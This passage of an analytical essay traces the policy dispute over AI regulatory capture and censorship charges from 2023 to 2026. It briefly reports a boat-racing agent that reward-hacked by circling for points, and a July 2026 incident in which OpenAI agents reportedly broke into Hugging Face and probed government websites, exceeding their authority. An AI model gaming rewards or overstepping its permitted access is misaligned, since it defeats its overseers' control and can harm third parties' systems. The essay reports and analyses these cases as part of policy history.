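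He kept his main positive proposal. OpenAI's GPT-2 announcement had recommended that governments monitor AI's effects on society and measure its progress, and five years later he was still confident that they should. He also wrote that if AI kept improving as he expected, governments might need to take "significant regulatory actions".

Clark attributed his rethinking to long walks and to reckoning with his own role, and he did not credit Andreessen. Some of it had begun by August 2023, between Andreessen's two essays, when Clark wrote in *Import AI 337* that people who were very confident of doom grew comfortable with "extremely authoritarian policy interventions" (Clark, 2023). He wondered whether AI could be made safer without "profound sacrifices on access or inclusivity". He did not mention Andreessen's first essay. But in his 2024 essay he warned safety advocates that they underestimated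 how unpopular their ideas were, so the public reaction had probably influenced him too.

An Anthropic co-founder's doubts about licensing are evidence against the theory that the leading laboratories all wanted it as protection from competitors, though he may simply dislike being regulated.

### Power as a danger of its own

Clark also conceded a point of principle. "Policy is a ratchet," he wrote, meaning that governments will never have less power in the future than people give them today. He wanted people to treat the power structures in AI proposals as "dangerous things in themselves". Mowshowitz had said much the same about licences. Clark overstated the point when he guaranteed that nobody could take such power back, since Congress deregulated American air fares in 1978 and later closed the agency that had controlled them. But agencies seldom disappear, so his warning is a good reason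 to put an expiry date in any law that creates one.

In the LessWrong discussion, Ngo explained why this divides people who all take the risk seriously. Those who put the chance of doom at 10 per cent had been natural allies of those who put it above 80 per cent. But he thought the rules the second group considered sufficient had a significant chance of causing a catastrophe themselves, through totalitarianism or because governments would handle alignment worse than companies.

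To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a strict rule removes four-fifths of the risk from AI but adds a 10 per cent risk of permanent tyranny, which both groups consider as bad as extinction. If someone puts the initial risk from AI at 80 per cent, the rule cuts the total to about 26 per cent and is well worth having. If someone else puts it at 10 per cent, the rule raises the total to about 12 per cent, so they could oppose it while agreeing about its effects.

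Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave the fullest account of the danger of concentrated power. In November 2023 he published *My techno-optimism*, which Fortune (2023) described as a response to Andreessen's manifesto. Buterin agreed with Andreessen that technology had done enormous good and that delaying it by even a decade would do great harm. He also thought American drug regulators were far too slow.

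Vitalik Buterin feared what a government could do with AI. Even the harshest emperors had to rely on distant officials and could not watch everyone, so their opponents could hide. With AI, a government could watch everyone. Buterin noted that OpenAI served more than 100 million customers with 500 employees, and feared that similar technology would let a political elite of 500 people, or a board of five, control a country. Robot armies would also replace the soldiers who might refuse an order.

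Buterin applied the same reasoning to the safety movement. In *My techno-optimism*, he complained of "far too many plans to save the world" that give a few people "extreme and opaque power". He wrote that licensing might lower the risk of extinction but raise the risk of permanent totalitarianism. In nine small online polls, he had asked whether people would prefer a single company, government or international body to have a monopoly on advanced AI, or everyone to wait ten years for it. The majority chose to wait in all nine, and by at least two to one in seven. His followers are hardly typical of the public, but their answers suggest that some opponents of licensing object more to monopoly than to delay.

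This led him to ask whether people might prefer a ban on the most advanced AI research, along with a requirement to open-source the models that remained legal. Unlike a simple halt, such a law would also end OpenAI's exclusive control of its current model.

Buterin's main proposal was "d/acc", in which "acc" stands for acceleration and "d" for defence, decentralisation and democracy, among other things. Developers would concentrate on technology that helps people protect themselves, such as faster vaccines, cleaner indoor air and more secure software. He admitted that this left the problem of superintelligent AI unsolved. He also doubted that many competing AIs would keep one another in check. Ethereum had needed deliberate effort to reduce one program's share of its network from above 70 per cent to below 45, and a self-improving superintelligent AI might gain a lead too quickly for anyone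 to respond.

Andreessen's manifesto prompted the essay, but Buterin's distrust of central power had already motivated his work on cryptocurrency. He was not a supporter of licensing who had changed his mind. A year later, in *d/acc* (2025), he still worried about both doom and "irreversible human disempowerment". 80,000 Hours introduced its podcast interview with him by saying that people who wanted to speed AI up and people who wanted to slow it down had both praised the 2023 essay.

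### What they did not concede

None of these writers accepted that the danger was invented. Buterin called the argument that AI could cause human extinction speculative but said it had survived more than a decade of scrutiny. He cited a 2022 survey in which machine learning researchers gave, on average, a 5 to 10 per cent chance that AI would kill everyone. In August 2023 Clark called AI safety "a real issue", because he had often seen AI systems behave in confusing ways and thought the techniques for aligning them were immature.

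In the 2024 issue in which he criticised licensing, Clark also replied to Milton Mueller of Georgia Tech, who had dismissed fears of AI partly because machines do not evolve. Andreessen had told Thompson much the same thing. Clark agreed that machines do not evolve today but thought this would probably change, since a system told to improve its score on a test might learn to produce better versions of itself. He later wrote in *Import AI 410* that many people who enter AI policy literally believe that AI could end the world, which conflicts with the idea that they are paid to pretend.

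Safety writers also did not accept that safety research is censorship. In the LessWrong discussion, the commenter Rudi C wrote that OpenAI's new "AI Safety" had been "nothing but censorship and double-think". Kokotajlo agreed with the same comment's warning about rules that spare powerful companies and disputed Rudi C's suggestion that safety advocates were pushing for totalitarianism, but he did not respond to the accusation of censorship. Another commenter, Wei Dai, whose parents had lived under a totalitarian government, supported a pause partly because he thought human-level AI would make such governments more likely.

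Clark came closest to accepting part of the speech claim when he wrote in 2023 that expensive models like GPT-4 were "political artifacts" with "encoded ideologies", a view similar to Andreessen's. But Clark was describing the companies' products, not alignment research, and he listed the models' politics among his reasons for thinking that "something must be done" about AI. Buterin preferred to give readers their own tools for blocking people and spotting scams and misinformation, so that there would be less need to fight over censorship.

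## Which replies persuaded anyone?

People seldom announce that they have changed their minds about a public dispute, but if a reply persuaded anyone, the accusers should have changed their claim, or third parties such as governments should have adopted a distinction the reply drew, for instance between catastrophic risk and content moderation, or both. Either change can have other causes, so its timing and the surrounding events also matter.

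### Sacks, Clark and Amodei

By 2025 the capture claim had supporters in the White House. That October David Sacks, a venture capitalist advising President Trump on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture. He was responding to an essay by Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder who had turned against licensing the year before.

In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Clark (2025) compared humanity to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom. When the child turns on the light, the shapes are only clothes on a chair. With AI, Clark said, the light shows "true creatures", and some people were spending huge sums to convince everyone otherwise. He described himself as optimistic about the technology but also "deeply afraid".

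Part of Clark's case was technical. In 2016 he and Dario Amodei, then colleagues at OpenAI, had described an AI agent learning to play a boat-racing game. The agent found it could score by driving through the same barrel again and again, so it went in circles, repeatedly set itself on fire and never finished the race. This is the kind of small, repeatable demonstration that Andreessen said the field lacked, though it fell far short of showing that AI could cause human extinction. Clark also pointed out that AI systems were already writing some of the code for their successors.

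He asked for little legislation. He wanted people who worried about jobs, children's safety or misaligned systems to force companies like his to publish what they knew, and he did not ask for licences or limits on anyone else's models. A suspicious reader could still point to one passage, where he said that a public crisis gives policymakers cover for "more ambitious things" and that a transparency regime should exist before the crisis comes.

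Sacks replied on X on 14 October, the day after Clark published the essay. He wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. He also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem".

| | Andreessen, June 2023 | Sacks, October 2025 |
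|---|---|---|
| Who spreads the fear | Sincere believers, and others whom he called paid doomers | Anthropic |
| Who profits | Chief executives he did not name | Anthropic |
| Which rules | Barriers that governments had yet to write | State AI laws |
| Who suffers | Start-ups and open source developers | Start-ups |

Sacks repeated the capture claim but cast one company as both the Baptist, who sincerely believes in regulation, and the bootlegger, who profits from it. His version was easier to answer than Andreessen's, which allowed that the believers were sincere and said they would lose anyway. Clark and Amodei were writing about the problem in 2016, years before Anthropic existed, and Clark had opposed the licences most likely to protect the company. Both facts count against the claim that fear is Anthropic's strategy, but they weaken the charge of fear-mongering more than the charge of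 capture, because a company can still exploit a fear that its founders really have.

The speech charge also came back when Sacks accused Anthropic of promoting "woke AI", according to 404 Media. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, had interviewed Andreessen about his essay in 2023 as co-host of the Aarthi and Sriram podcast. He now wrote of an "AI safety industrial complex", as Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*. Krishnan argued that safety groups had long been allied with the left, were angry at losing influence, and were using California to make law for the whole country. He explained the warnings by party politics, whereas Andreessen in 2023 had mostly explained them by money, vanity and cult belief.

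The Decoder reported that Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas. A week later, Amodei (2025) gave a fuller answer in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. Anthropic was plainly an incumbent by then, with annualised revenue that Amodei said had grown from $1 billion to $7 billion in nine months.

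He answered the charge of capture by pointing to the $500 million revenue threshold in California's SB 53. He wrote that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the threshold and had supported it to protect start-ups. He added that tens of thousands of start-ups were Anthropic's customers, so it would make no sense to damage them. The threshold is the better argument, because a firm trying to shut out small rivals would hardly have helped to exempt them. Some start-ups compete with Anthropic, and a company can want its competitors to fail even if it wants its customers to do well.

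Amodei answered the charge of political bias separately. He cited a study by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, that found Anthropic's main model less biased than those of most other large providers, and a Stanford study of users' perceptions that gave no reason to single the company out. He chose both studies, so they show at most that Anthropic was not unusual. He also wrote that developers "are never fully in control of their outputs", using a point close to the alignment problem in its narrower sense to answer a complaint about speech.

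Neither answer visibly moved Sacks. He denied that he was targeting Anthropic, and said the company had deliberately presented itself as an enemy of the administration. Reid Hoffman, a venture capitalist whose firm had invested in Anthropic, called it "one of the good guys". Sacks responded by attacking Hoffman's political spending, and Elon Musk sided with Sacks in a one-word post. By December Amodei was in Washington trying to mend relations. Jones (2025), in *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC*, listed winning the AI race as something Amodei and Trump agreed on. Amodei's statement had likewise opened with praise for Vice-President Vance and ended with common goals. This approach may have improved relations, but it relied on agreement about China and medicine and did not require anyone to accept the argument about risk.

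### Andreessen's firm

Andreessen Horowitz was still criticising state AI laws as a burden on start-ups in 2025. It reissued the manifesto podcast in January 2026, which is weak evidence of what anyone thinks now, but the firm probably would not have done so if it regretted the manifesto.

By 2025 Andreessen Horowitz's allies had changed more than its argument. In August the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the firm and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to spend against strict AI regulation. In June 2023 OpenAI had been the obvious candidate for the "bootlegger", the company that would profit from regulation. OpenAI had since moved away from licensing, so the alliance shows that the firm was willing to work with the president of a leading laboratory when they wanted the same policy, but not that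 any safety writer had persuaded the firm.

### The House of Lords

The UK House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee was the first official body to weigh the charges at length. For its report *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), members heard 41 expert witnesses and read more than 900 pages of written evidence. Andreessen Horowitz submitted some of that evidence, warning that large AI companies must not be allowed to set up a "government-protected cartel" on the strength of "speculative claims of AI risk". The wording is very close to the June essay's.

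The committee largely accepted the capture claim and called the risk "real and growing". It thought capture could happen without a plot, because officials who lack technical knowledge may come to depend on a small group of private experts, and if those experts all think alike, the rules may end up favouring their companies. The committee wanted government to measure how new rules affected competition, have outsiders challenge its proposals, train officials and consult publicly on technical standards. The minister had offered no stronger safeguards when members asked him. After the government's response, the committee's chair, Baroness Stowell, complained that the government was still doing too little about capture, according to Computer Weekly.

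Yet the committee also wanted mandatory safety tests for the riskiest models, and thought it would be "naïve" to rely on voluntary promises from a few firms. It accepted Andreessen Horowitz's warning but not the firm's conclusion. Daniel Kokotajlo took a similar position on LessWrong a few months later, that capture is likely but regulation is necessary anyway.

The safety side largely failed to persuade the committee of the danger itself. The committee called concerns about existential risk "exaggerated" and thought it highly likely that no such disaster would happen within ten years. It took catastrophic risk more seriously, but defined it as more than 1,000 British deaths and tens of billions in damage, which is far short of extinction. It thought a catastrophe on that scale was unlikely within three years but was troubled that nobody had agreed on warning signs.

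The committee treated catastrophic risk and bias as separate problems, as Patel had asked in 2023. But it gave the AI Safety Institute, the government's new testing body, the job of both looking for warning signs of catastrophe and developing ways to detect discrimination. The committee listed disinformation with terrorism and cyber attacks as an immediate security risk. It evidently saw no harm in the arrangement Andreessen feared, in which one institution handles dangerous capabilities and some questions about content.

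### Paris

Vice-President JD Vance made both charges at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. He opened by saying that he had not come to talk about AI safety. Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025) lists his four priorities as American leadership, avoiding excessive regulation, removing ideological bias from AI, and growth that benefits workers.

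Vance's version of the capture charge was milder than the one Sacks would make. He told the summit that when a very large incumbent asks for safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the incumbent. Most of the safety writers who replied to Andreessen could have agreed with that. On speech, Vance promised that nobody would turn American AI into "a tool for authoritarian censorship" (Fox News, 2025).

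Vance listed regulation and bias separately, but his supporters often combined them. The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised him for rejecting regulation that was "risk-averse", "speech-limiting" and based on the precautionary principle. Vance conceded that safety concerns would not all "go out the window", a remark Hodges (2025) quoted in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*. He left room for work on dangerous systems, but he did not credit safety researchers in his speech with distinguishing that work from censorship.

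### Britain drops the word "safety"

Three days later, at the Munich Security Conference, the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that the institute would study how people might use AI to make chemical and biological weapons, attack computer systems, commit fraud or sexually abuse children. It would not focus on "issues such as bias or freedom of speech", which other programmes in his department would handle.

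No government had stated the safety researchers' distinction so plainly. Kyle also kept the part of their work that Andreessen found absurd. In his statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025), he cited a report led by Yoshua Bengio and said that dangers might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. He could have left that sentence out, which suggests that he wasn't only trying to please Washington.

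The official account of the institute's history was less convincing. Kyle told Parliament that the new name reflected the priorities the team had "always" had, and Fortune (2025) reported a similar claim by the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, that it had focused on security from the start. But LBC's *Rebranded AI Security Institute to drop focus on bias and free speech* reports that when Rishi Sunak founded the institute in 2023, he promised it would explore all the risks "from social harms like bias and misinformation" up to the most extreme. A civil servant had also told the Lords committee that the institute would examine societal harms and bring in professional ethicists. An outsider in 2023 who thought that "AI safety" included speech could therefore cite the prime minister's own statement.

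Some of the objections came from people who worried about the harms that the institute would no longer work on. UKTN (2025) reported that the fact-checking charity Full Fact called the change "disappointing". Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of technology, also objected in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. Both assumed that bias belongs under "safety", as Sunak had said and Andreessen had alleged. The researchers who feared extinction had been looking since well before 2023 for a word that covered only their own concern.

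The evidence fits both readings of the renaming. Kyle accepted the distinction in substance when he moved bias and speech to other programmes and kept weapons, hacking and loss of control. He dropped the word "safety", evidently because he thought it no longer conveyed that distinction. He said the change brought the institute into line with public expectations. It came three days after Vance's speech, which suggests that American expectations mattered too, but three days is a short time to redesign an institute, and the plan may well have been older than the speech. The narrower remit still includes some work that touches on content, since fraud and child abuse both involve what a model will produce. Andreessen had accepted limits on child abuse material in his first essay.

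The United States did something similar in June 2025, when the Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center kept the tests for dangerous cyber and biological capabilities, the work that the charge of censorship was supposed to discredit. But the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, repeated the charge, saying that people had long used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. When Britain renamed its institute, it had explained that the institute did not police speech.

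### The White House accord

Congress gave the accusers less than they wanted. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. The vote shows that few senators were willing to block state laws if that meant having no rules at all. Some were thinking of children's safety or musicians' rights, so it isn't evidence that they had accepted an argument about catastrophe.

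President Trump sounded unpersuaded well into September 2026. Axios reported in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs* (2026) that by the middle of that month he had rejected calls for guardrails on AI and said the only one it needed was a "strong and smart" president. On 29 September he signed an accord on "super intelligence" with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which the Associated Press described in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to "self-police" AI development* (2026). The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the work. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

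The president had not changed his mind about regulation. He vowed on the same day never to "stifle" AI, and an agreement that leaves companies to supervise themselves is consistent with both statements. But he was now treating very capable AI as something that needed controls and auditors. His government had dealt with political bias through a purchasing order in July 2025, and it was now dealing with dangerous systems through a separate agreement whose main terms concern how companies control them. The safety writers had asked for the two issues to be separated, but this doesn't show that anyone in the White House had read them.

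The accord also does not fit the capture claim well. Andreessen had warned of "government-blessed" AI vendors, and a president did give six very large companies his blessing. But the accord creates no barrier for start-ups, and it commits the signatories to so little that capture through weak rules is the more plausible worry. On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo. It is too early to say whether Clayton will ask the companies for more than they have promised.

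### Arguments and incidents

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, after the Lords report and the British renaming, so the incident cannot explain either. Those came from arguments, politics or both. The Lords had heard the arguments directly, and the committee quoted the witnesses who made them in its pages on capture. No comparable evidence links Kyle's decision to a particular reply, and a minister who wanted to avoid conflict with Washington would have had reason to say much the same things.

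The accord is harder to explain. The break-in alone did not change Trump's tone, since he dismissed guardrails two months later. The Associated Press reported that in the two weeks between that remark and the signing, OpenAI paused training of its latest models after disclosing that its agents had probed government websites. The heads of the laboratories were also publicly calling for restraint. Trump may have responded to the incidents or to the executives, or he may have wanted to head off a law. The companies had a similar range of motives. Such light, voluntary terms would suit any of these motives, so the text of the accord cannot show which mattered most.

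People also had to decide what the Hugging Face break-in meant. Anyone who had never heard of alignment could have treated it as an ordinary security failure and asked for better passwords. Those who knew the argument would have asked why the agents exceeded their authority and whether stronger agents would do it again. The years of argument may therefore have influenced how people interpreted the break-in, even if they had persuaded few people beforehand. The outside auditor in the accord fits this account, since Bengio had asked the Senate for independent audits in 2023. But Altman had asked for them too, and large companies were already used to auditors.

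Andreessen is the only accuser who said in advance what would change his mind, and the break-in came fairly close to his test of an AI doing devious things on its own initiative. If he changed his mind now, the break-in would be the reason, because he had already heard and rejected the arguments. He could also keep his view and fairly say that engineers found and contained the problem, as he had always expected.
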